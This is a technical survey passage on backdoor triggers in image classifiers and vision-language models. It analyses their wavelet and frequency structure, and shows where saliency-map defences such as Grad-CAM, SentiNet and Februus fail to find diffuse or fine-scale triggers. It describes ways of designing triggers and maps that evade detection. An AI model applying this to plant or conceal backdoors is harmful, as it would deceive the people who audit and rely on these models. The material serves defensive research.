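Some triggers add no fixed pattern to the image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly. It places a 4×4 grid of control points over the image, gives each point a small random offset, and interpolates smoothly between them to give every pixel its own offset. Every poisoned image uses the same offsets. Each new pixel takes its value from the offset position in the clean image, usually as a weighted average of neighbouring pixels.

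In one dimension, a pixel that samples a fraction a of the way towards its right-hand neighbour changes by

a · (right neighbour − pixel)

With a = 0.25, the row 0, 0, 8, 8 becomes 0, 2, 8, 8, and the difference is 0, 2, 0, 0. A vertical edge therefore produces a line one pixel wide in the difference. In the Haar transform, half of the line's energy is in level 1 and a quarter is in level 2, wherever the line lies. Flat regions do not change. So although the field of offsets varies only at coarse scales, the change it makes to an image is often fine-scale and follows the image's edges.

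The training procedure affected whether the network learned the warp or pixel-level artefacts. With ordinary poisoning, Nguyen and Tran found that the model relied on the artefacts. When they used the method from *Neural Cleanse* to search for a small pattern that would activate the backdoor, they got a few scattered points. They then added a "noise mode", in which 20% of the training images received a randomly disturbed version of the warp and kept their correct labels. With this mode, the recovered pattern was about as large as that of a clean model. The trigger's wavelet energies were the same in both cases, since only the training differed.

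The model trained with noise mode also had an ASR of 96% on images displayed on a screen and photographed with a phone. Photographing a screen changes pixel values, so this model probably did not depend on the exact fine-scale differences.

*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces the number of brightness levels in each colour channel from 256 to 32, spaced about 8.2 apart. A pixel with the value 100 moves to the nearest level, 98.7, a change of −1.3. In a flat area where every pixel is 100, this would darken the whole area evenly, so the change would be at coarse scales.

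The attack also uses dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. Most pixels in the flat area are still rounded to 98.7, but about one in six is rounded up to 106.9, so the average stays at 100. The change now alternates between −1.3 and +6.9 over short distances and nearly cancels over larger ones. Dithering therefore moves the change's energy towards fine scales, in a pattern that depends on the picture.

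Wang, Zhai and Ma intended the trigger to depend on the image. In their definition, an image's own quantisation change should activate the backdoor, but the change computed from a different image should not. An analyst who finds the important coefficients in one poisoned image therefore cannot expect them to work as a trigger in other images.

Some images hardly change. Pure black and pure white are both among the 32 levels, so in a handwritten digit almost all the pixels that change are grey ones at the edges of the strokes. *3S-Attack* (2025) reports that the method consistently fails on MNIST because clipping to the valid pixel range removes the changes, but Wang, Zhai and Ma report an ASR of 99.79% on the same dataset. Differences in implementation may explain the disagreement.

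### What "high-frequency trigger" describes

The choice of wavelet alone can change the scale label a trigger receives. With length-4 Daubechies filters, a 2×2 square far from the image's edges has 23% of its energy in level 1 when it aligns with the wavelet grid and 53% when it is shifted one pixel diagonally. With Haar filters, the figures are 0% and 75%.

Resizing also moves a trigger between levels. Doubling an image's width and height by repeating each pixel turns every pixel into a uniform 2×2 block, so level 1 becomes empty and its former contents move to level 2. A one-pixel checkerboard would then lie entirely in level 2 HH. Abad and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 128 pixels, which would shift a trigger already in the image by two levels, or by about two with smoother interpolation. A trigger of fixed pixel size stamped on after resizing would not shift.

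Many papers give patch sizes as a percentage of the image, so a patch's scale also depends on resolution. A square that covers 4% of the image is about 6 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image and 45 pixels wide in a 224-pixel one. Abad and colleagues survey attacks whose triggers range from a single pixel to a patch covering 25% of the image. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), which measured the traces left by ten attacks, recommends reporting the trigger settings, the image resolution and whether a measurement uses training or test triggers. Wavelet studies should also report the trigger's position on the grid and the choice of wavelet.

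"High-frequency" describes the checkerboard well, as long as nobody resizes the image. It fits white noise only in the sense that most coefficients are in level 1. It is wrong for the ramp and for SIG on large images. Whether it fits a small square depends mostly on where the square falls on the grid. For WaNet and BppAttack, it describes a difference between the clean and triggered images that changes with every picture. A defender who searched only level 1 would miss several of the most common triggers.

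## Triggers designed for a chosen frequency band

Some attackers choose a trigger's frequencies deliberately, unlike those behind most of the triggers discussed so far. They usually do this to hide the trigger from people or detectors, and sometimes to help the network learn it from fewer examples. Published designs range from the finest details to gradual changes in brightness across the image, and designs at both ends of this range succeed on well over 90% of images.

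### Measures of visibility

Papers on these attacks mostly use three measures of visibility. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the mean squared pixel change, MSE, with the largest change possible:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255²/MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. The SIG stripes, with an amplitude of 20 brightness levels, have an MSE of 20²/2 = 200, which gives a PSNR of 25.1 dB. At 40 dB the typical change is about 2.5 levels, and at 47 dB it is about 1.1. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images, and a lower value means they are more similar.

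PSNR contains no information about frequency. A trigger with a given energy has the same PSNR whether that energy is in the finest wavelet band or the coarsest.

### Middle and high cosine frequencies

*An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Neural Cleanse*), presents FTrojan, a trigger at one middle and one high frequency of the cosine transform. The attack divides the image into blocks of 32×32 pixels and uses frequency indices 15 and 31 in both directions within each block. A cosine with index k in a row of N pixels has a frequency of k/(2N) cycles per pixel, so these indices correspond to 15/64 = 0.234 and 31/64 = 0.484. Because the block size is fixed, these frequencies are the same in a 32-pixel image and a 224-pixel one, whereas those of SIG depend on the image width.

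The Haar transform leaves 70% of the middle-frequency component's energy in level 1, although that frequency is nominally in the level 2 band. The component varies both horizontally and vertically, and only the part that passes the low-pass filter in both directions goes on to level 2. That part is cos⁴(πf) of the energy, or 30%. Even length-14 Daubechies filters leave about 59% in level 1, ignoring the borders. The high-frequency component, nominally in level 1, is almost entirely in that level's HH subband with either wavelet.

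A cosine's frequency can also fall almost exactly on the border between two levels. In a row of 224 pixels, the cosine with index 111 has a frequency of 111/448 = 0.248, just under the 0.25 that separates levels 1 and 2. If the pattern varies only along the row, 49% of its Haar energy is in level 1 and 51% is in level 2, so assigning such a trigger to a single level would be misleading.

With 5% of the training set poisoned, FTrojan reached an ASR of 99.25% to 99.97% on five datasets: handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10, PubFig and a 16-class subset of ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.07 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the PSNR was 40.9 dB and the SSIM 0.995. Wang and colleagues also tested each frequency alone. On every dataset, the ASR was at least 97.86% with the middle frequency and at least 99.12% with the high frequency.

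In colour images, FTrojan changes only the two channels that encode colour differences, because people are less sensitive to these than to brightness. Converting a poisoned image to greyscale with the standard weights therefore cancels the trigger, apart from rounding and clipping errors. A wavelet analysis of brightness alone would find almost no trace of the trigger, so the analyst has to apply the wavelet transform to the colour channels separately.

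### Frequencies to which the model is sensitive

In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, Hammoud and Ghanem (2021) used a clean network to choose their trigger's frequencies. They trained the network, added one Fourier wave at a time to its inputs and recorded the error rate, which gave a map of the network's sensitivity to each frequency. Their trigger uses the frequencies where the error was highest.

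This trigger has no fixed wavelet level, because the map changes with the network and the dataset. The attack also overwrites the chosen components instead of adding to them, so the change in pixels depends on each image's original content at those frequencies.

With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) on a ResNet18 was 99.44% for CIFAR-10, 98.99% for CIFAR-100, 98.62% for traffic signs and 87.74% for ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images stayed within half a percentage point of that of a model trained without poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, the ASR rose sharply from 1.54% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 72.31% at 0.2%.

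On ImageNet, the PSNR was between 46.2 and 47.6 dB for five networks, with an SSIM of 0.9998 and an LPIPS below 0.001. The trigger may be easier to see in small images. Hammoud and Ghanem limited the square root of the trigger's energy to an average of 2 on ImageNet and 1 on the other datasets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the first limit corresponds to 45.8 dB for a 224×224 image, but the second corresponds to only 34.9 dB for a 32×32 image. The PSNR is lower for the smaller image because the change is spread over far fewer pixels.

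The sensitivity map describes a clean model's ordinary errors, but it doesn't measure how much a backdoored model's target score depends on the same frequencies.

### Wavelet detail bands

Two attacks use wavelets directly. *WaveAttack*, by Xia, Yue and colleagues, changes only the HH subband of a level-1 Haar transform. They had added the same noise to each of an image's four subbands and found the change in HH the hardest to see. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the attack reached an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and a 20-class subset of ImageNet, with a PSNR between 40.67 and 50.12 dB. When they replaced Haar with a Daubechies wavelet, the ASR was 95.60% on CIFAR-10 and 80.43% on CIFAR-100. The drop of nearly 20 points on CIFAR-100 is substantial, although they describe the effect of the wavelet as limited.

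This trigger is the best case for wavelet analysis because all of its energy is in a subband that would hold only 25% of the energy of white noise. But this holds only if the analyst uses the same wavelet and grid as the trigger. Cropping one row and one column from the image puts the four pixels behind an isolated HH coefficient into four different blocks, like those of the shifted 2×2 square in the previous section. Their energy is then divided equally among LL, HL, LH and HH, so a crop that nobody would notice cuts the HH share from 100% to 25%.

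In the configuration that Xia and colleagues describe, a visibility score for the training images can't be applied to the test images, because the multiplier on the trigger is 100 times larger at test time. Multiplying a fixed trigger by 100 lowers the PSNR by 40 dB, ignoring clipping.

The second attack, DUBA, comes from *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* by Gao, Chen and colleagues. It first inserts details from another image at levels 2 and 3, avoiding the finest level, then blends the result with the clean image in the Fourier and cosine domains. Across three networks and four datasets, the ASR was between 99.02% and 99.98%. The PSNR was 36 to 38 dB, the SSIM at least 0.972 and the LPIPS at most 0.0201.

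Part of the finished trigger's energy lies outside levels 2 and 3, because the attack removes the trigger from some pixels, and the resulting abrupt changes move energy to finer scales. Another stage changes the pixels by altering only the phases of the clean image's Fourier transform, which leaves the amplitude spectrum of the whole image unchanged. For example, shifting the phase of a wave by 10° produces a difference with 3% of the wave's energy. A defender could find this difference by subtracting the clean image, but not from the poisoned image's amplitude spectrum alone.

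Hiding the trigger this way makes the attack less effective. As Gao and colleagues mixed more of the clean image back in, the attack success rate fell from 99.98% to 20%.

### Low frequencies

Zeng and colleagues themselves produced the best-known counterexample to the idea that triggers are high-frequency. They optimised a smooth trigger for CIFAR-10, restricting it with a low-pass filter. Its ASR was 97.25% at a poisoning rate of 10%, and neither the trigger nor the poisoned images had high-frequency artefacts. Clean accuracy was 84.54%, compared with 85.50% for the baseline. The network learned the trigger quickly, reaching an ASR of about 95% after one epoch, when accuracy on the training set was still below 30%.

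Smoothness alone did not make a trigger work well. When Zeng and colleagues applied a low-pass filter to random patches and natural images, the five triggers had an average ASR of 75.54%, and average clean accuracy was only 76.29%. The optimised trigger is also easier to see than the high-frequency ones. Hammoud and Ghanem describe it as visible in the image, as do Gao and colleagues.

FIBA, an attack designed for medical images, mixes the low-frequency amplitudes of a second image into the clean one. It leaves the phases alone, which preserves most of the picture's structure. Other teams that tested it reported very different results, as these figures for CIFAR-10 show:

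| Attack | Tested by | ASR | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | Wang and colleagues | 99.97% | 40.9 | 0.995 |
| FTrojan | Xia and colleagues | 100% | 44.1 | 0.998 |
| WaveAttack | Xia and colleagues | 100% | 47.5 | 0.998 |
| DUBA, on ResNet18 | Gao and colleagues | 99.98% | 38.0 | 0.977 |
| FIBA, on ResNet18 | Gao and colleagues | 99.26% | 29.5 | 0.962 |
| FIBA, on ResNet18 | Xia and colleagues | 75.40% | 26.1 | 0.973 |

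The two results for FIBA differ by 24 percentage points on the same dataset and type of network. On ImageNet, Hammoud and Ghanem report a PSNR of 18.05 dB for FIBA and Gao and colleagues report 30.56 dB, so the mean squared change was about 18 times larger in Hammoud and Ghanem's tests. The teams probably used different trigger images or mixing strengths. A ranking of attacks by visibility is only reliable when one team has measured all of them under the same settings.

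A wavelet attack can also put its trigger in the coarse approximation (LL) subband. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, present WABA, which blends a trigger image into the level-2 LL subband. This changes frequencies below about 0.125 cycles per pixel and leaves the detail subbands of levels 1 and 2 unchanged. They tested it on two sets of aerial and satellite images, UCM (2,100 images) and AID (10,000), with 30% of the training images poisoned. With ResNet18, the two trigger images they tried gave success rates of 73.33% and 88.76% on UCM, and 96.22% and 97.56% on AID.

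These rates are not comparable with the others because Dräger and colleagues count any misclassification of a poisoned image as a success, even though the attack is meant to move each image to the next class in the list. A clean ResNet18 already misclassifies 4.3% of untouched UCM images. The researchers judged visibility by eye, and reported a slight change in visual style for one trigger image and visible horizontal patterns for the other.

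When they also varied the wavelet level, very low frequencies were enough for a backdoor on AID but not on UCM. At level 5, which leaves the trigger only frequencies below about 0.016 cycles per pixel, the success rate was 96.50% on AID and 34.38% on UCM.

On UCM, Dräger and colleagues directly compared putting a trigger image into the low band with putting it into the detail bands. With one trigger image, the low band had the higher success rate, 73.33% against 64.10%. With the other, the rates were almost equal, 88.76% and 89.13%. These results are weak evidence for their conclusion that the low band generally works better. The detail-band run with the 64.10% success rate also had a clean accuracy of only 74.48%, so something had gone wrong with the training as a whole.

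Later attackers have used low frequencies to make triggers more robust. Qiao and colleagues, whose tests of filters on BadNets appear in the previous section, searched for a small low-frequency change that would survive such filtering. *3S-Attack* is designed to make poisoned samples look normal in their pixels, their spectra and the network's internal features. It builds the trigger from features of ordinary images and embeds it in the frequency domain under a limit on pixel changes.

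### Selected wavelet-packet bands

*WPDA* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) spreads the trigger over several wavelet-packet subbands, using four of the 16 for CIFAR-10 and 16 of the 64 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It never changes the lowest subband, because that subband strongly affects how the image looks. In an ordinary DWT, one of the four CIFAR-10 subbands would belong to level 2 and the other three to level 1, one in each orientation. The trigger's energy is therefore concentrated in narrow bands spread widely across the spectrum.

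WPDA needs very few poisoned images. With two among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, its ASR was 98.12% on PreAct-ResNet18 and 77.50% on VGG19. None of the seven other attacks tested exceeded 13% at that poisoning rate. On PreAct-ResNet18, WPDA also reached 85.01% on CIFAR-100 with two poisoned images and 80.99% on Tiny ImageNet with four. Song and colleagues checked visibility with SSIM, mean squared error and example images.

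They call the selected subbands the critical frequency regions, meaning those the network would focus on, but they choose them from dataset statistics, without using a model. They score each subband by the absolute value of its average coefficient over all the training images. A subband with many coefficients of +8 and equally many of −8 would score zero, even though it has a lot of energy and might matter a great deal to the network. The attack also uses a strong trigger when there are few poisoned images. Its success shows that networks can learn a trigger in these subbands from two examples, but not that they depend on these subbands more than on others.

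### A trigger's energy and the model's reliance on it

The FTrojan trigger has equal energy at its middle and high frequencies, and either one alone was enough to plant a backdoor. A network trained with both may therefore respond to only one, and the trigger's spectrum cannot show which.

Networks also differ in how well they learn a given type of trigger. Song and colleagues tested the smooth trigger of Zeng and colleagues, which they and *BackdoorBench* call LF. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, its ASR was 86.46% on PreAct-ResNet18 and 1.89% on VGG19. The method computes its trigger from a trained classifier, so the two networks may have received different patterns. VGG19 did learn another low-frequency trigger, WABA, in the same tests. WABA's ASR was 97.93% on VGG19 and 99.19% on PreAct-ResNet18, this time counting only images assigned to the target class.

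Filtering gives some evidence that FTrojan and WaveAttack rely on fine detail. When Xia and colleagues applied a Gaussian filter to poisoned CIFAR-10 images, FTrojan's ASR fell from 100% to 10.07% and WaveAttack's from 100% to 16.72%. However, as in the blur test by Qiao and colleagues, clean accuracy also fell, here to between 69% and 73%. A Wiener filter reduced FTrojan's ASR to 12.13% but WaveAttack's only to 77.08%, although all of WaveAttack's energy is in the finest diagonal subband. WaveAttack may have survived because its trigger is much stronger at test time.

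*FreqDoor* (September 2026) provides the most direct test of separate bands, using vision-language models. It changes the amplitudes of selected Fourier components, again without changing the phases. On Flickr8k, a set of captioned photographs, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of images with BLIP-2, 99.8% with InstructBLIP and 98.4% with LLaVA. Gaussian blur reduced these rates to 61.5%, 75.9% and 8.5%, so the backdoor in LLaVA seems to have depended on fine detail far more than the one in InstructBLIP.

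Another experiment on InstructBLIP restricted the trigger to one band at a time. The success rate was 50.4% with the low band, 4.0% with the middle band and 3.2% with the high band. This fits the blur result, since blurring mostly removes the higher frequencies. The full trigger did much better on InstructBLIP, succeeding on at least 83.6% of images in every dataset, so the middle and high bands probably helped when combined with the low band.

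The experiment does not separate how much the model relies on a frequency band from how much energy the trigger has there. *FreqDoor* mixes in a fixed proportion of another image's amplitudes. Natural images have much larger amplitudes at low frequencies, so the same proportion usually changes the low band more than the others. A fair comparison would give the triggers for all three bands the same energy.

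The result also may not extend to image classifiers. The attack trained only the small module that connects the image encoder to the language model, so the backdoor could use only what the frozen encoder already passed on. A classifier trained on poisoned data can develop new filters for the trigger, as the traffic-sign networks of Gu and colleagues did. The pattern in InstructBLIP is not a general rule, because classifiers learned FTrojan's middle-frequency and high-frequency triggers separately, with an ASR above 97% each time.

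## What pixel saliency maps show and miss

Saliency maps have a good record of finding patch triggers, and at least two defences depend on them. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) runs Grad-CAM on a suspicious image to find the region that most influences the label, then cuts out this region and pastes it onto clean images. If most of those images switch to the same label, the region probably contains a trigger. A large piece of an ordinary object can also change labels by covering what was underneath, so *SentiNet* also pastes in a meaningless pattern of the same shape and measures how much it affects the classifier.

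*Februus*, by Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), deletes the region that Grad-CAM highlights, fills the gap with an image generator and classifies the repaired image. In tests on patch triggers, the attack success rate fell from 100% to nearly zero. Both defences assume that the trigger fits inside a compact region.

### Example maps for patches

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, trained a classifier to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays and put a trigger, a black square between 1×1 and 4×4 pixels, on 40% of the training images. On a clean X-ray, the Grad-CAM map centred on the lungs. When they added the trigger to the middle of the same X-ray, over the breastbone, the map shifted towards it.

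Nwadike and colleagues also ran Grad-CAM on a middle layer of the network, which located the trigger more precisely. The feature maps in the two layers have the same dimensions, so a finer grid cannot explain the improvement. They suggest that a few black pixels are a low-level feature, which earlier layers may detect better. Their evidence is a single X-ray at three stages of the network's training.

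In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) show similar shifts in saliency maps for traffic signs and photographs. A yellow square made a classifier read a 30 speed limit as a 50, and the Grad-CAM map shifted towards the square. After their defence, TRIM, painted over the square, the map returned to the centre of the sign. This evidence also comes from a few example pictures, and every trigger in them is a patch.

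Instead of using Grad-CAM, TRIM divides the image into regions, repaints one at a time and checks whether the label changes. It skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because these are probably the main object or the background. A trigger that covers the whole image would not form its own region. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that TRIM cut the attack success rate of a "blended" trigger on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 6.13%, but the triggers in that comparison measured only 3×3 pixels.

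### How accurately maps locate a patch

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) report measured rates instead of examples in *What Do You See?*. They used backdoors to test attribution methods, because researchers who plant a trigger know where it is and can check whether a map highlights it. They planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers with three network designs. In half of the models, the trigger was a grey square of 20, 40 or 60 pixels. The other half had eight triggers each, which differed in texture, colour or shape, and each trigger led to a different target class.

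For 100 test images, the researchers produced saliency maps with seven methods, traced the edges in each map and drew the smallest box that contained them all. They then calculated two scores, overlap and recovery rate. Overlap is the area shared by this box and the true trigger's box, divided by the total area the two cover. Recovery rate is the share of images that return to their correct label when the researchers replace the pixels inside the detected box with those from the clean image.

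The table gives both scores for four of the methods when the trigger is a single square in the bottom right corner. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by a more detailed gradient map. LIME hides random groups of pixels and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output.

| Network and trigger width | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
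| VGG-16, 20 pixels | 0.54 / 73% | 0.26 / 63% | 0.63 / 88% | 0.56 / 98% |
| VGG-16, 40 pixels | 0.32 / 45% | 0.17 / 13% | 0.37 / 45% | 0.49 / 75% |
| ResNet-50, 20 pixels | 0.26 / 56% | 0.16 / 100% | 0.62 / 82% | 0.57 / 97% |
| ResNet-50, 40 pixels | 0.20 / 79% | 0.59 / 100% | 0.80 / 98% | 0.39 / 68% |
| AlexNet, 20 pixels | 0.60 / 98% | 0.35 / 49% | 0.53 / 82% | 0.43 / 86% |
| AlexNet, 40 pixels | 0.47 / 73% | 0.40 / 63% | 0.45 / 64% | 0.52 / 86% |

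No method was best everywhere. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an overlap of only 0.16 with the 20-pixel square but a recovery rate of 100%, because the detected region covered the whole trigger and a lot of its surroundings. For example, a 50×50-pixel box around a 20×20 trigger would have an overlap of 400/2,500, or 0.16.

On VGG-16, the plain gradient marked only the edges of large squares. The gradient's recovery rate was 24% with a 60-pixel square in the corner. Even a nearly perfect box sometimes failed, because the few trigger pixels outside it were enough to activate the backdoor.

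Lin and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that only LIME uncovers the entire trigger. LIME had the best recovery rate in 14 of the 18 models with eight triggers, but its average overlap in the single-trigger models never exceeded 0.57. When the triggers differed in shape, its overlap was between 0.13 and 0.18, so its boxes must often have been much too large.

Guided Grad-CAM's high overlap also calls for some caution. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized the weights in a network's upper layers and found that the Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed. A method that mainly follows edges could find a sharp-edged sticker whether or not the model relied on it.

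These scores would be useless for a diffuse trigger. The true box would be the whole image, so a map with a few specks near each border would have an overlap close to 1. Replacing everything inside the detected box would then restore the clean image, so the recovery rate would be close to 100% even if the map were pure noise.

### Two failures on whole-image triggers

Wang and colleagues tested their FTrojan attack against several defences, including Februus. They report that it evades or seriously weakens them, and attribute this to the trigger spreading over the entire image. The result is better evidence about Februus than about the saliency maps it relies on. Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong area, but Februus would have failed even with a good map, because deleting one region leaves the trigger in place everywhere else.

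Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present an attack called Grond in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. Grond adds one fixed pattern to every triggered image and changes no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels on ImageNet. They optimise the pattern on a separate classifier to push images towards the target class. With 200 ImageNet classes, the attack success rate was 94.11%. The backdoored model's Grad-CAM maps looked like those of a clean model for both triggered and clean images.

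They conclude from this that an existing defence based on Grad-CAM would fail too. The evidence is again a small set of pictures, with no measure of how similar the maps are.

Grond also differs from an ordinary diffuse trigger in two ways that could affect the map. After each round of training, the attack finds the neurons most likely to be involved in the backdoor and resets their weights to the layer's average, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons. The pattern also imitates features of the target class, so the network may process it much as it would a real object. Xu and colleagues did not separate these effects from those of the trigger's size and low amplitude. Their pictures show that a successful backdoor can leave Grad-CAM looking normal, but other diffuse triggers may not.

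### Coarse grids and rescaled heatmaps

Grad-CAM cannot show a pattern finer than its grid. On a 224×224 image, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 7×7 cells, each 32 pixels wide. This grid cannot show even the six stripes of SIG, which is among the coarser triggers at this image size. The stripes need at least twelve cells across the image, one for each light band and one for each dark band.

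A coarse map could still reveal that something unusual covers the whole picture by showing high values in every cell, but plotting software can remove this evidence. Many plotting routines subtract the smallest value and divide by the new largest one, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. Suppose three neighbouring cells have the values 1, 3 and 1 because of an object in the middle, and a diffuse trigger adds 10 to each, making them 11, 13 and 11. After rescaling, both sets of values become 0, 1 and 0, and the two heatmaps are identical.

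This may partly explain why Grond's maps looked normal, though nobody has tested it. A defender can check by plotting the raw values for clean and suspicious images on the same scale. A raised background would suggest a diffuse trigger but would not reveal its pattern.

### Flat maps and lost signs

Methods that work at full pixel resolution avoid the coarse grid but have a different problem with repeating patterns. For example, a model's score might be a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that alternate between +c and −c like a one-pixel checkerboard. The trigger adds 1 to pixels with weight +c and subtracts 1 from those with weight −c. With the clean image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients (IG) multiplies each pixel's weight by its change. This gives c · 1 on half of the pixels and (−c) · (−1) on the others, so every pixel gets the same attribution, c.

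The map is correct because all the pixels contribute equally, but it is flat, so a reader can't recognise the checkerboard in it. A map of absolute gradients is flat for the same reason.

Other patterns produce structure in the map that differs from their own. If the weights follow the SIG stripes, the attributions are proportional to sin², which is never negative and has two peaks in each cycle, so the map has twelve bright bands where the trigger has six. The distortion is worse for FTrojan's high-frequency component, at 0.484 cycles per pixel. Twice that frequency is 0.97 cycles per pixel, which is more than a pixel grid can represent, so the map would show a gradual change in brightness that repeats every 32 pixels and none of the fine texture.

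These examples assume the defender has a clean copy of the image. With a black baseline instead, the rest of the picture can hide the trigger. Suppose the stripes cover a uniform grey area with a brightness of 128, and the model's weights are c · sin, matched to the stripes. Without the trigger, the positive and negative attributions cancel exactly. Stripes with an amplitude of 20 raise the average attribution to 10c per pixel, which is their true effect on the score, but the attributions of individual pixels range from −108c to +148c.

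If the software then plots absolute values, the average is about 80c with or without the trigger, because the stripes strengthen half of the bands in the map and weaken the other half by the same amount. The two heatmaps therefore look equally bright overall, although the signed attributions add up to exactly the trigger's effect.

Saliency maps can also lose information about colour. The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues keep only the largest absolute value among the colour channels at each pixel, so they can't distinguish a pattern that raises red and lowers green from one that raises both. This limitation is relevant to FTrojan, whose trigger consists of colour changes that leave brightness almost unchanged.

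Keeping the signs is only a partial solution. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) show in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that the sign of the averaged gradient in IG depends on how far from the image the averaging extends, so a negative value does not always mean that the pixel counted against the label. They recommend squaring the gradients before averaging so that positive and negative values do not cancel. This makes the maps more reliable in that respect, but it also discards the signs that an oscillating trigger leaves.

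### Cleaning up a noisy map

Plain gradient maps usually look speckled, and researchers have developed several ways to clean them. One of the causes of the speckle, according to Mehrpanah and colleagues, is that the gradient amplifies rapid fluctuations in a model's output. For example, in f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x), the sine term never changes the output by more than 0.01, so the function is almost a straight line. But its slope is 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11, so the sine term dominates the gradient.

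SmoothGrad, a common remedy, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients. This removes the ripple but keeps the overall slope. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that taking the gradient suppresses slow fluctuations and averaging suppresses fast ones, so the two steps together act as a band-pass filter. The amount of noise determines which band remains. In the variant that squares the gradients, changing the amount of noise can even reverse which of two pixels appears more important.

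In this analysis, "frequency" means how quickly the output fluctuates as a single pixel gets brighter or darker, not how fine the stripes or texture are across the image. The result therefore does not imply that SmoothGrad erases fine-scale triggers. On a 32×32 image, the SIG stripes have an energy of about 205,000 in each colour channel, which gives a total size (the square root of the energy) of about 450 brightness levels. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 25 levels at each pixel also has a standard deviation of 25 levels along the stripe pattern. A filter matched to the stripes would still detect them easily, although the noise might disrupt other parts of the network.

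Smoothing the map itself is riskier. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found that noise at high spatial frequencies contaminates the gradients that many attribution methods use. Their method, FORGrad, removes frequencies above a cut-off chosen for each network design, and it consistently improved the scores of existing gradient methods.

Saliency maps of any network are likely to contain such noise. Max pooling, for example, passes the gradient back to only one position in each block, which creates speckle even if the model treats the whole block alike. Removing this speckle loses little information about ordinary objects, because the evidence for a dog or a car extends over many pixels.

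Smoothing can remove the evidence of a fine-scale trigger along with the noise, because both are in the same frequency band. In the checkerboard model, the signed gradient alternates between +c and −c. Averaging it over 2×2 blocks gives zero everywhere, so the cleaned map would suggest that the model ignores the trigger. Taking absolute values before averaging would give a flat map of value c, which at least shows that the model is sensitive to something. Averaging would leave a low-frequency trigger, such as the brightness ramp, almost unchanged.

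The cut-off therefore determines which triggers a cleaned map can reveal. Tuning it on clean images does not favour keeping the trigger's frequency band, because those images don't contain the trigger. No one seems to have measured how FORGrad affects maps of backdoored models, so the size of the loss in a real network is unknown. A cautious analyst would keep the unfiltered signed gradients alongside the cleaned map.

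### Unknown signals and manipulated maps

Someone who knows that the trigger is a yellow square can easily see that a heatmap has moved towards it, but a defender who does not know the trigger has a much harder task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to rely on artificial signals in the images and tested whether explanations would reveal this to a user who did not know the signal.

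The methods tested, including attribution maps, were ineffective at detecting a model's reliance on a planted signal, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also made the opposite error, suggesting that a model relied on a signal when it did not. These signals were planted correlations, not backdoors, but a blurred background resembles a diffuse trigger in that it covers a large area, changes fine detail and has no outline for a map to highlight.

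An attacker can also tamper with the maps. Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, trained networks whose saliency maps are normal on clean images but misleading when a trigger is present, while the predicted label stays correct. During training, they penalised the network whenever its map for a triggered image differed from a target map that highlighted only the image's border. A second version instead reduced the scores of the pixels that had mattered most.

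The method could fool Grad-CAM, plain gradients and a third technique that does not use gradients, either separately or all at once. One trigger was a moiré pattern, the faint interference lines that appear in photographs of screens, laid over chest X-rays.

Fang and Choromanska did not combine this with a change of label, but their training penalty could in principle be added to an ordinary backdoor. Using the penalty requires control over training. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, distinguish attackers who run the whole training process from those who influence only part of it, for example by contributing data. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger faces the first kind of attacker, so a saliency map that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model is safe.

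### Maps made without a triggered image

All the successful maps so far came from images that contained the trigger. Two methods try to work without such an image by looking for a general bias in the model instead of explaining a particular prediction.

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, build a single picture of what the model associates with a class. Starting from a black image, they repeatedly calculate what changes would move a batch of sample images towards that class, average those changes and add the result to the picture. A limit on the picture's total energy encourages coherent shapes. They tried this on three backdoored VGG-16 models. In their example, a Nike logo made the model predict "castle", and the pictures for "castle" contained recognisable traces of the logo.

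They state that their study does not cover invisible triggers. The method's cleaning step also suppresses parts of the picture that the network's convolutional layers respond to only weakly. This makes the shapes clearer to a viewer, but it might remove a faint pattern for the same reason that filtering a gradient map might.

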